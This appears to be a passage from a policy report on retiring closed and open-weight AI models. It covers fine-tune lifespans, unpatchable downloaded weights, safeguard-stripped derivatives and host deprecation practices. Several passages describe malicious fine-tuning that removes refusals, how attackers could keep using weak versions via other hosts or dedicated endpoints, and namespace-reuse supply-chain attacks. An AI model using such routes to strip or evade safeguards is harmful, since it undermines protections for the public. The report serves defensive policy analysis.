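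Sawers wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude could still be fine-tuned through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. As on Azure, two companies would have to respond to an attack there.

### How long an undetected fine-tune can run

Retiring a model limits how long a malicious fine-tune of it can last. The table gives this limit for an attacker who tuned the model as soon as tuning opened or, for GPT-4.1, on the date of the model version. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the count starts in August 2023, when OpenAI announced the current tuning interface. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) gives 20 August 2024 as the opening date for GPT-4o.

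| Model and service | Earliest start | End date | Longest possible run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI | 22 August 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 38 months |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI | 20 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1, OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-4.1, Azure | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2027 | 30 months |

If attackers made malicious models from GPT-4.1 at a steady rate over its 21 months at OpenAI, the average one would run for about ten and a half months before the base model was retired. Retirement is much slower than the attack, which takes only hours. Someone who wants answers to a particular set of dangerous questions could collect them in an afternoon.

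Routine retirement is more useful against lasting misuse, such as a business secretly selling access to a model without safeguards. It also removes old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, that the vendor no longer protects as carefully as its newer ones.

When a vendor retires a model, how much an attacker loses depends on whether customers can tune its successor. In mid-2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced tuning for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so an attacker whose older model expires can try the same data on a newer one. The attacker has to get past the current checks again, but honest customers probably have more work because they also need to confirm that their products still function. OpenAI offers no tunable successor, so its shutdown is much more effective against attackers, but it is also much more disruptive for everyone else.

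A vendor could get some of the benefit with less disruption by making each fine-tune expire unless it passes a new safety test every few months. Honest customers could then keep most of their models for the base model's full life. The tests would still miss some attacks, so the vendor would also need the final shutdown.

### What customers lose

Some customers had built valuable products on these models. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o fine-tuning in 2024, it promoted a software engineering assistant from Cosine. Cosine's tuned model solved 43.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, which was the best result at the time. OpenAI also told customers that fine-tuned models "remain entirely under your control". Customers could control their data and decide when to use their model, but they couldn't keep it running after OpenAI shut down its base model.

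The first loss is the money and work that went into the model. In the 2026 thread about the closure, a customer with models tuned from GPT-4.1 mini asked, "So i would have wasted money and compute on it?" Cristobal asked whether customers would have to pay for tuning again each time Google retired a base model. *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (tianpan.co, 2026) compares a fine-tune to a private copy of someone else's software, which is cheap to make but expensive to keep up to date.

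OpenAI's customers won't be able to pay for tuning again. The company recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models that end in January. Digital Matters notes that Luna costs less per token than any of them. But it reasons before answering by default, which can raise the total cost, slow down answers and break older plugins. Customers have to test for these problems over Christmas and New Year.

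OpenAI's argument for prompting is persuasive for customers who tuned a model mainly to produce a fixed format, because GPT-6 Luna is much newer than GPT-4.1 and can probably follow a written description of the format. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant quoted by Sawers, argues more broadly that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. The argument is weaker for customers who have already tried prompting. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who used a tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters wrote that prompting and retrieving reference documents were not enough for a consistent personality. Another customer in the thread needed accurate answers in a specialised profession and had found general models inadequate.

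Customers also had trouble finding out when their models would stop. In its May notice, OpenAI promised to keep fine-tuned models running until it "deprecated" their base models. Under OpenAI's definitions, GPT-4.1 was deprecated on 14 October, when the company announced its shutdown, but the fine-tuned models keep running until January. Users had to explain the difference to one another on the forum. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) found another source of confusion on the same OpenAI page, where customers could still read in old entries that retirements would not affect their fine-tunes.

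Retirement also makes earlier results impossible to reproduce. Researchers and businesses often choose a dated model version, called a snapshot, so that they can repeat a test under the same conditions. As Digital Matters points out, those who had chosen the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o for this reason lost it in October. After 14 January, other security researchers won't be able to use OpenAI's public service to repeat the audits by Egler and colleagues on the same attacked models, or to check whether OpenAI ever fully fixed the attack that Kazdan and colleagues reported. A vendor could avoid this by keeping retired models available to approved researchers, since it can end public access without deleting the weights.

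Only some customers can move to another closed service. For example, Google serves its tuned Gemini 3 models only through its US and EU regions, which would rule them out for a business that must keep its data in Canada. Customers can instead tune an open-weight model, as Sawers notes. If they run it on their own machines, no vendor can shut it down, even if its safeguards fail.

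## Why downloaded weights stay unpatched

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can publish a safer version but cannot change, disable or even count the existing copies. Attackers benefit as much as honest customers from having a model that no vendor can shut down.

### Copies with no update channel

A developer who learns of a fine-tuning attack can't correct the weights on somebody else's disk. A web browser regularly checks its maker's server for a newer version and installs it. A file of weights can't update itself this way because it contains only numbers, which a separate program under the user's control reads and uses in its calculations.

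A developer could try to put updating code in the weights file itself. Python's pickle format, which many older models use, can run code when a program loads the file. But *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) treats this ability as a security flaw, and Hugging Face uses scanners that flag suspicious files. An automatic updater would look much like malware to these scanners. Anyone could also remove the updater by saving the weights in a format that holds no code.

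The developer doesn't know who has the copies. Hugging Face counts a download whenever someone requests a model's files. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that a company that downloads a model once and runs a large service from its own copy may count as a single download.

Even a developer who could contact every holder would need all of them to cooperate. If $n$ people hold copies, and each independently keeps theirs with probability $p$, the chance that at least one copy survives is

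$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1,000 people hold the file and each is independently 99% likely to delete it on request, the chance that at least one copy survives is about 99.996%. Anyone who still has a copy can upload it again.

OpenAI and Z.AI both acknowledge that a developer can't undo an open release. OpenAI also told developers in its *gpt-oss model card* that they might need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its services.

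### Derivatives multiply the problem

Many people who download a model make derivatives of it, such as a fine-tune, a merge with another model, or a compressed copy that runs on a laptop. Each derivative has its own weights, calculated from the original model's. If the developer publishes a safer model, the maker of each derivative has to repeat the work on the new version, or find a way to transfer it, and then persuade users to switch.

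Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research. Their number had grown by 180 to 210 a day that year. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure as more than 300,000. The two counts may differ because Hugging Face included only derivatives on its own site.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that a model can pass its safety tests before release and still have derivatives that would fail them, and nobody has to test those derivatives before people use them. With each generation, the models in use differ more from the one that was tested.

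Warnings don't reliably reach derivatives either. Nguyen and colleagues followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged for flaws in their files, such as hidden code, rather than for missing safeguards. Public code on GitHub still referred to 22.1% of them, although the most common reference was to a harmless test model. Developers had also fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 derivatives. One flagged text classifier had 24 derivatives, and only four of them had moved to a safer file format, which is a much easier fix than restoring a model's refusals.

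Some derivatives exist purely to remove safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies of models like these. People published about 89 new originals a month before November 2025, and about 338 a month after a tool automated the work.

The people who compress a model are usually not the people who made the original, so copies can remain under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites after the original disappears. 10a Labs concludes that taking down the original "does not meaningfully reduce availability". One account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the count. 10a Labs reports that copies persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many.

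These counts are approximate. 10a Labs used a language model to classify the pages and had no people check the results, and several pages can hold the same weights. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a lower figure of more than 6,500 models in July 2026. That isn't evidence of a decline, because it covers only models that carried certain tags. OpenAI's gpt-oss was part of the same trade. Hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since its release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

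### The weakest available version sets the risk

Suppose that $V$ is the set of versions still available, and that $r_i$ is the harm an attacker with a given budget could do with version $i$ after removing its safeguards. An attacker who is free to choose will pick the most useful version, so the risk is

$$R = \max_{i \in V} r_i$$

If the developer adds a successor $s$, the risk becomes

$$R_{\text{new}} = \max(R,\; r_s)$$

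This can never be lower than $R$. For example, suppose the old version scores 6 on a harm scale and the hardened successor scores 3. An attacker can still use the old version, so the risk stays at 6. If the successor is more capable and scores 8 once someone has stripped its safeguards, the risk rises to 8. A vendor that keeps its weights closed can shut down the old version, which removes it from $V$ and, in the first case, lowers the risk to 3.

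For honest users, the average matters more than the maximum. If $u_i$ is the share of honest use that goes to version $i$, and $d_i$ is how often that version gives a harmful answer nobody was trying to get, the overall rate is

$$D = \sum_i u_i d_i$$

Suppose the old version gives unsafe answers to 5% of risky requests and the new one to 1%. If 80% of honest use moves to the new version, the overall rate for honest use falls from 5% to 1.8%. A safer successor is therefore worth publishing, even though it won't stop a determined attacker.

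Many attackers aren't determined, and the maximum overstates the risk from them. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications built on models without safeguards and found that 43% mentioned Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, in their documentation. Only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. A single family of models, available by default in Ollama's library, was used in 30% of the applications. People who take whatever is easiest to install may well end up with a safer model if it becomes the easiest to install. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes the many users who lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from the highly motivated few.

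A model can also become less dangerous with age, because its hacking ability is less useful once defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. But accurate instructions for making a poison, for example, will work as well in ten years as they do now.

Developers use much the same reasoning to justify a release. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. In effect, the company checked whether $r_s$ was much larger than $R$, which is the right comparison for a single release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also holds that a worst-case assessment of an open model has to consider malicious fine-tuning.

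Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's approach compares each release against a baseline that moves. If ten releases in a row each exceed the previous maximum by 5%, an increase few would call substantial, the risk ends up 63% higher. A closed vendor that misjudged one of these steps could withdraw the model, but with open weights each mistake raises the baseline for the next comparison.

### How long superseded versions last

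Lambert and Brand list the most downloaded open language models in each size class, with total downloads from Hugging Face up to 23 May 2026. The lists include several models and their direct successors.

| Older model | Downloads | Successor | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 58.7 million | v0.3 | 31.3 million |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 133.8 million | Qwen 3 8B | 63 million |
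| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 21.6 million | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 11.9 million |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24.8 million | R1, May 2025 update | 8.8 million |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 42 million | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 152.4 million |

The older model has more downloads in four of the five pairs, partly because it has been available longer, so the totals don't show which version people use today. Automated tests that repeatedly download the same model also inflate the totals.

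Figures for a single year avoid the first problem. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) reported that people downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both from 2024, more than 500 million times in 2025. But Lambert and Brand, who filtered out suspicious spikes in the earlier data, counted only 476 million downloads for all Llama models between November 2023 and March 2026. Both counts show heavy demand for old models, but neither is precise.

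Other evidence suggests that many users switch quickly. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that about half of the list of the site's 1,000 most popular models changed from one snapshot to the next, far more than among ordinary software packages. On OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, Llama's share of open-model use fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero that August. The data covered only the ten most used models each month, so a little use probably continued. People who rent a model by the request can switch by changing a name in their code. But the old files stay on Hugging Face and on other people's disks, where an attacker can still get them.

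People who run their own servers seem to be much slower to upgrade. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026 for publicly reachable Ollama servers and found 152,137 addresses. They also tracked the addresses running versions without the fix for each of five known security flaws. By the end, only 0.43% to 2.90% of these had upgraded, depending on the flaw. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and some of those owners may have set up a newer version at a different address. The most common version over the year dated from 2024 and lacked the fix for a flaw that could let an attacker take over the server.

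This study measured updates to Ollama, not to the models, and people who leave a server open to the internet are probably more careless than most. Still, updating Ollama is easy compared with replacing a model and retesting everything built on it. Llama 3 and Mistral also persisted, appearing on 360 of the 362 days.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that users of Keras, a library for building models, were also slow to update. After a release with critical security fixes, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer versions.

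### Two attempts at withdrawal

In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them. The licence did not allow the researchers to pass the weights on. About a week later, somebody posted on the forum 4chan a link to a complete copy, and people began sending the files directly to each other over a peer-to-peer network.

Meta responded with takedown requests, including a copyright notice to GitHub about a tool for downloading the weights. GitHub removed the tool, but this did not affect the copies people already had or the peer-to-peer network. Within days of the leak, a programmer published software that could run LLaMA on a laptop. That July, Meta released its successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

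Runway officially released the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image-generating model, on Hugging Face in October 2022 under a licence that let anyone redistribute them. The model became a popular starting point for derivatives, some of them abusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* states that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory urged sites to stop distributing, where feasible, models based on version 1.5 that lacked added safety measures.

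Runway deleted its Hugging Face page in August 2024 without giving a reason. Software that fetched the model by its old address stopped working, which mostly inconvenienced honest users. Other users soon uploaded a copy to Hugging Face under a different account. The many derivatives, which had their own pages, also remained available.

Meta acted within weeks and had never allowed anyone to redistribute the weights, while Runway acted after almost two years and had allowed it from the start, yet both models remained available. The companies could only get a particular page or tool removed, which deters casual users more than determined ones.

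### Licence clauses on updates and termination

Some developers have tried to use licences to deal with old versions. The early OpenRAIL licences, which combine free use with a list of forbidden uses, covered the first Stable Diffusion models and BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. They required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. The developer reserved the right to update the model electronically and to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that broke the licence.

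Google's first terms for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, contained a similar duty in February 2024. Google soon dropped it, and Stability AI had already left it out of the licence for Stable Diffusion 2. Google kept the right to restrict use that broke the terms. It could also end the agreement with a user who broke them, and that user then had to delete every copy of Gemma and every derivative.

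These clauses are hard to enforce against anyone running a model privately. The developer cannot exercise a right to restrict use remotely without a connection to the user's machine. It would have to discover the breach and identify the user, and might then have to argue in court about what counts as a reasonable effort. A business could reasonably reply that the new version broke its product. Someone who got the weights from a stranger may never have agreed to the licence, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

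Bans on particular uses have the same weakness as a duty to upgrade, since an attacker who ignores a ban on building weapons will also ignore that duty. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese organisations used Meta's open models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

No developer appears to have enforced an update clause in court. The clauses probably have the most influence on established companies, which are also the most likely to upgrade without being told. They may also give a developer grounds to ask a host to remove a copy. Many newer models have no update clause. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users a perpetual, irrevocable right to use and share the weights if they meet a few conditions. OpenAI could not use that licence to make anyone upgrade.

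### The case for permanence

Honest users benefit from a model that nobody can change. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. A researcher who keeps a known set of open weights can repeat an experiment on the same model years later. The results may still vary a little with the hardware, software and any compression.

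Businesses benefit for the same reason. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that running a model on one's own machines guarantees access to the same version without depending on anyone else, but that such a model is difficult or impossible to monitor. OpenAI could have prevented the trouble its customers faced in January by giving them the weights of their fine-tuned models, but it would then have lost the power to shut down the malicious ones.

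Open weights also let outsiders inspect a model. Hossain and colleagues had the weights of 21 models, so they could test them and discover that several published defences barely worked, and other teams can check their results on the same models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use the same access to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Inspection still seems worthwhile for any model that is already public, since attackers have the weights whether or not researchers study them.

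People other than the developer can repair a model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) presents a safety patch for fine-tuned open-weight models that requires no further training. The researchers studied derivatives of small models on Hugging Face, of one to two billion weights, including some whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. They had in mind an organisation that wants to use somebody else's fine-tune, doesn't know exactly how it was trained, and has to decide whether to deploy, block or patch it. It doesn't have to wait for the original developer, who may have lost interest or gone out of business. The patch helps only those who want a safer model, because an attacker can leave it off.

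## Versioning and retiring open models on hosting services

Many people use open models through a hosting service instead of downloading them, and the host can replace or withdraw its own copies. Whether customers get a safer version depends on how the host names versions, what it records about customers' fine-tunes, and how it retires old models.

### How a fix would reach a host's customers

If a developer learns that an attack strips the safeguards from its open model and publishes a version that resists the attack better, every host needs to know about it. Researchers who break a closed model know which company to tell, but the developer of an open model may not know who hosts it, because a permissive licence lets any company do so without asking.

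A host that gets the warning has to work out which of its models share the weakness. It may run the same model in several forms, such as compressed copies that cost less to serve. Together AI, an American host, once let customers fine-tune six variants of Llama 3.1 405B, according to its *Deprecations* page. After identifying the affected variants, a host has to find the fine-tunes built on each one, offer a replacement, move or re-test customers' adapters, and stop serving the old version.

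How a host versions and retires an open model depends largely on whether customers request it by a snapshot or by an alias, a name that the host can point to a newer version.

| Step | Customer uses a snapshot | Customer uses an alias |
|---|---|---|
| Identify who uses the weak version | The name in the request shows it | The host has to know where the alias pointed on each date |
| Find the fine-tunes | The job record names the exact base | The record is useful only if the host stored the version behind the alias |
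| Offer a replacement | The customer has to change the name | The host can repoint the alias |
| Move or re-test adapters | The adapter stays on its old base until somebody moves it | The host has to stop the adapter from following the alias to an untested base |
| Stop serving the old version | Requests fail | Requests go to the new version |

Adapters need the most care when a host replaces a base model. According to Fireworks AI's *Deploying Trained Models*, a guide from another large host, customers have to pair an adapter with the exact base they trained it on, which may differ from the public weights on Hugging Face. Fireworks also approves some of its serving configurations only for particular versions of a model. With an unapproved configuration, the deployment can start without an error but ignore the adapter and answer like the base model. A host that moved customers to a safer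 base without checking these pairings could break their products in ways that are hard for customers to diagnose.

### Automatic updates or stable behaviour

A host can move thousands of customers to a safer model overnight by repointing an alias, but the change can also break their products. Together AI therefore sorts new releases into upgrades and new models. An upgrade belongs to the same family as its predecessor and behaves much like it, and safety tuning counts as an upgrade. Together redirects customers to an upgrade after three days' notice. But if a change in safety policy noticeably affects the answers, Together treats the release as a new model. Both versions then run for two weeks, and customers have to switch themselves.

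How quickly a safety fix reaches customers therefore depends on how much they would notice it. A version that is harder to fine-tune but answers ordinary requests as before could replace the old one within three days. A version that refuses far more requests would reach customers only as they switched, and the products of those who didn't switch would stop working after two weeks. This seems a reasonable compromise for honest customers, but it does little to stop attackers, because Together keeps the older version of an upgraded model available on dedicated endpoints (machines reserved for one customer), which attackers can also rent.

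Together's redirects also mean that a model's name doesn't guarantee which model will respond. Requests for DeepSeek-V3-0324 go to DeepSeek V3.1, even though the date in the name suggests a fixed snapshot. Requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights go to one with 14 billion. By November 2026, Together had removed DeepSeek V3.1 and the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 from its shared service, but it still listed active redirects to both.

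Microsoft leans further towards stability. Once a model on Azure is generally available, Microsoft stops changing its weights, so it has to release safer weights as a new version. Security patches to the software around the model don't change its answers. On standard deployments, customers can choose to switch versions when Microsoft sets a new default, when their current version retires, or never, in which case their deployment stops working at retirement. Customers who reserve capacity always have to switch versions themselves.

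AWS, Amazon's cloud business, doesn't automatically move users to another model when it retires one. Under its *Model lifecycle* policy, which covers models added to its Bedrock service on or after 7 September 2026, requests to a retired model fail.

Researchers have good reason to want fixed versions, and Solaiman and colleagues list unannounced version changes among the risks of using a model over a network. For safety fixes, however, the default setting matters more than the range of versions customers can choose from. Customers who never think about versions are the least likely to read an advisory, so they would benefit most from automatic updates. A business that runs its own tests could opt out for a few weeks.

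### Why hosts retire open models

Hosts already retire open models often, mostly for commercial reasons. In its *Changelog*, Fireworks AI explains a round of removals in November 2026 as a way "to better serve newer, higher-performance replacements". Under FriendliAI's *When is a model deprecated from Model API* (2026), a model with little traffic may be retired. W&B, which sells tools to AI developers, retires older models to make room for those most in demand.

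Demand is a poor guide to when a model should be retired for safety. A popular model with weak safeguards has the most customers and probably the most fine-tunes, but hosts keep it running longest for commercial reasons. Fireworks AI promises at least two weeks' notice before removing a model and allows longer for popular ones (*Do you provide notice before removing model availability?*).

Two weeks' notice of retirement is short compared with the months that closed vendors often give. W&B promises at least two weeks, and DigitalOcean's *Model support policy* sets the first notice at 14 days before retirement. Databricks' *Retired models policy* gives 30 or 90 days, during which only customers who used the model in the 30 days before the announcement keep access. Several hosts could therefore withdraw a weak model within about a month of a warning by following their ordinary procedure.

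The larger hosts differ in whether they name safety as a reason to move faster.

| Host | Usual notice for an established model | Safety as a stated ground for faster removal |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | 2 or 3 weeks | No |
| Fireworks AI | At least 2 weeks | No |
| Amazon Bedrock, models added since September 2026 | 6 months for most, 45 days for some | Only for GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model |
| Azure | At least 60 days | Yes, for security or compliance problems |

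Microsoft can retire a model faster than usual over a security problem, which it calls an emergency retirement, and it applies the same lifecycle to the open models in its catalogue as to OpenAI's. It doesn't define a security problem, so it is unclear whether a model with easily removed safeguards would count. AWS commits to not retiring some models before a set date. It mentions an exception for safety or compliance only for GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's own retirement terms.

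A host without such a clause can probably still act. Together AI's terms of service, for example, reserve the right to change its services and to suspend a customer's access to prevent a credible risk of harm. But these rights don't oblige a host to act, and customers can't plan around an unwritten procedure.

None of these hosts gives a fine-tuning attack as the reason for removing an open model. Together probably stopped serving Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 22 August 2024 as part of a routine clear-out, since it removed dozens of unrelated models the same day, although Runway also deleted the model's page that month.

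### One model, several end dates

Hosts also set retirement dates independently. The table compares the dates Together AI removed models from its shared service, the dates Microsoft planned in June 2026, and the dates in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models added to Bedrock before September 2026.

| Model | Together AI | Azure, as planned in June | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
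| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 6 February 2026 | 13 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 6 March 2026 | 13 June 2026 | 30 March 2027 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14 May 2026 | 13 July 2026 | 30 March 2027 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14 May 2026 | 13 August 2026 | 30 March 2027 |

Together removed Llama 3.1 8B in March 2026, but its customers could still have used the model on Bedrock for months, and existing Bedrock customers can keep using it for more than a year after Together's removal. This is convenient when a model is retired for commercial reasons, but if it is retired for safety reasons, an attacker could also move to whichever host removes it last, so hosts would need a common deadline.

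Retirement dates don't follow version order either. Microsoft planned to retire the May 2025 update of DeepSeek R1 on 13 July, a month before the original. It named no replacement for either, or for the three Llama 3.1 and two Llama 3.2 models due to retire on 13 June. On 30 September 2026, AWS moved 26 open models from nine developers to their final stage, all with the same end date.

Retirement may also mean only that a model leaves the shared service, where many customers use the same running copy and pay by the token. Fireworks told users of gpt-oss-120b to move to a dedicated deployment of the same model. FriendliAI states that it does not deprecate models on dedicated endpoints. Honest customers can therefore keep a product running by renting a whole machine. If a version were dangerous, the same policy would let an attacker keep using it easily, because someone who needs only a few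 hours of answers could rent a machine for just that long.

### What happens to customers' adapters

When a model on Bedrock enters its final stage, which AWS calls Legacy, AWS stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs on it. Customers who have already tuned the model can keep using their version and create new deployments of it. This policy would suit a safety retirement well if the host also re-tested existing fine-tunes in the meantime, because it blocks new fine-tuning attacks immediately and gives honest customers time to move.

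AWS's *Announcing on-demand deployment for custom Meta Llama models in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) introduced a way for customers to run newly tuned versions of Llama 3.3 without reserving machines, starting on 15 September 2025. AWS moved Llama 3.3 to Legacy on 30 September 2026 and will retire it on 30 March 2027, so a malicious fine-tune deployed on the first day could run for about 18 months. AWS may cut off customers who don't use a Legacy model for 15 days, but this is more likely to affect an honest business with a seasonal product than an attacker who uses the model every week.

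Fireworks also separates training from use. On 1 October 2026 it paused one of its tuning services, so customers could no longer fine-tune 70 models there, but the models they had already trained kept running. Together removed about 100 models and variants from its tuning service on 29 July 2026. It suggests replacements for most of them but doesn't explain what happens to the adapters that customers had already trained.

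Adapters can also keep an old base model in service. Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations* (2026) announced a round of retirements but spared the variants that accept adapters, including a version of Llama 2 from 2023. The company promised to tell customers when newer bases were available, so they could train new adapters before it retired the old bases. This benefits customers, but they may end up using models with some of the oldest safety training in the catalogue.

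The replacement a host suggests often can't use the old adapter, so the customer has to train again. For example, Together recommended Qwen3.5-9B to users of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but the two models come from different developers and have differently shaped weights. The replacement also isn't always newer. Together suggested Llama 3.1 8B to customers who had been tuning small Llama 3.2 models, although Meta had released it two months before Llama 3.2.

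Re-testing is also harder for a host than for a closed vendor. Fireworks, for example, accepts adapters that customers trained elsewhere, so it may not have their training data. Access to training data made the audits by Egler and colleagues much more effective.

### Fine-tunes that customers can download

Unlike closed vendors, many hosts let customers download the weights of their fine-tuned models. According to Together AI's *Download model*, customers can download the adapter alone or merged into the base model, and can choose a copy from earlier in training. Fireworks AI lets customers download both the adapter and its base model.

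If the host discovers that a customer trained an open model to cause harm, it can close the account and stop serving the model, but the customer may already have downloaded it. A safety test before the first download would help only with attacks that the host can detect at the time.

For a small model, letting the attacker download the adapter adds little danger, since they could have trained it at home. It adds more for the largest models, because the host supplies the computing power for training and the attacker only has to store the adapter. Running the largest models is still expensive. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running DeepSeek V3 locally took eight high-end chips costing about $256,000, plus servers. An attacker who can't afford that has to rent machines or take the adapter to another host. Revocation at the original host therefore barely hinders users of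 small models and only inconveniences users of very large ones.

Downloads let honest customers carry on elsewhere if the host retires a base model. A host that stopped offering downloads would remove one of the main reasons for choosing an open model and lose some customers to competitors that still offered downloads.

### Version records on Hugging Face

Hosts usually get open models from Hugging Face, so they could in principle use its records to identify a weak version. The site stores each model in a Git repository, which tracks changes to the files and gives each saved change, or commit, its own identifier. Customers can request the exact files from a particular commit, but if they give only the model's name, it works as an alias for the latest version.

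A publisher can also state which base model a derivative came from, and Hugging Face uses these statements to link the base model's page to its derivatives. If the links were complete, a developer could list every public derivative of a weak version within minutes. But the uploader fills in this information, so someone who has removed a model's safeguards can leave it out. Uploaders who do name the base model normally don't specify the commit.

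Publishers can also gate a model, requiring people to log in, share their contact details and sometimes wait for approval before they can download it. Gating can't recall files that people have already downloaded, but it gives the publisher a list of people to warn. This list is about as close as open weights come to the customer records that carmakers use for recalls, though it leaves out everyone who got the model from a copy elsewhere.

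Publishers use version names inconsistently. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues examined more than 52,000 language models and found 148 different naming practices. About 41% of the changes to weight files appeared neither in the model's name nor in its documentation. When publishers distinguished major from minor releases, both contained much the same kinds of changes. A warning about "version 1.1" of a model could therefore be ambiguous, so citing a commit would be much safer.

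Hosts also give models their own names. AWS lists DeepSeek V3.1 under two identifiers, one of which gives the version only as "v3". It also lists "Gemma 3 27B PT" with an identifier ending in "it", although "PT" normally stands for pre-trained and "it" for instruction-tuned. These slips are small, but a host acting on an advisory would need to know which type of model it was running, because pre-trained models usually have much weaker safeguards than instruction-tuned ones.

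### When somebody else takes a deleted name

Retiring a model by deleting the publisher's whole account can put the model's users at risk. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that other people could register the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts. The new owner could then publish a different model at the old address, and any software that requested the original by name would fetch the replacement.

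Two researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found models in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues whose original publishers no longer had accounts on Hugging Face. They registered some of the abandoned account names, uploaded models containing their own code, and got that code to run on both companies' cloud services. They also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names someone else could take over.

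Moving a model to a new account can also let an impostor replace it. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so users notice nothing. If the publisher then deletes the old account and somebody else registers its name, the redirect stops working and anyone still using the old address gets the impostor's model.

Saraf and Balassiano told Google in February 2025. Google now checks every day for models whose publishers have disappeared, and blocks new deployments of them. A publisher who wants to withdraw an unsafe model would do better to keep the account and leave a notice on the page, ideally with a link to the successor, because deleting the account could expose users to something worse than the withdrawn model.

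OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* repeats the usual advice that users pin each model to a particular commit and keep a copy in a trusted place. Pinning helps because a request for a missing commit fails, whereas a request by name might fetch an impostor. But it also blocks genuine safety updates, so users who pin a model need somebody to tell them when to change the commit.

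### What a safety retirement would need

A host could retire an unsafe open model in an orderly way if it had an exact version identifier, an advisory, lineage records, a deadline and a tested replacement. Parts of all five exist, mostly because hosts need them for ordinary business. The right-hand column of the table describes possible improvements that are not common practice among the hosts discussed here.

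| Element | What exists | What would have to be added |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | Commit identifiers on Hugging Face, and dated model names | Use of the same identifier by every host |
| Advisory | Public warnings about flaws in model files | Similar warnings about weak safeguards |
| Lineage records | Hosts' tuning records, and base-model links on Hugging Face | The exact base version for every derivative, across hosts |
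| Deadline | Commercial end dates, and Microsoft's emergency retirement | A shared date that also covers dedicated endpoints |
| Tested replacement | Hosts' suggested replacements | Published results of fine-tuning attacks on the replacement |

The commit identifier would be the easiest to add. A host could show the original commit beside its own name for the model, along with any compression it had applied. Customers would then know what they were running, and the host would know which of its variants to check after a warning about a commit.

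An advisory about weak safeguards would be harder to write than one about a software flaw, because almost any open model will lose its safeguards with enough training. A flaw that lets a file run hidden code, by contrast, is either present or absent. The advisory would have to explain how much worse the affected version is than its alternatives, and for which kinds of harm. It could do this without describing the attack. The developer would be the natural author, but hosts would also need to accept warnings from researchers in case the developer no longer maintains the model.

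A model's lineage is easiest to track within a single host, which needs to know the base model of every adapter to run it. Tracking gets much harder once a customer downloads a merged model, because the merged file contains no separate adapter and the customer can upload it elsewhere under any name. A host could ask customers to declare the base of any model they upload, and honest customers would mostly comply.

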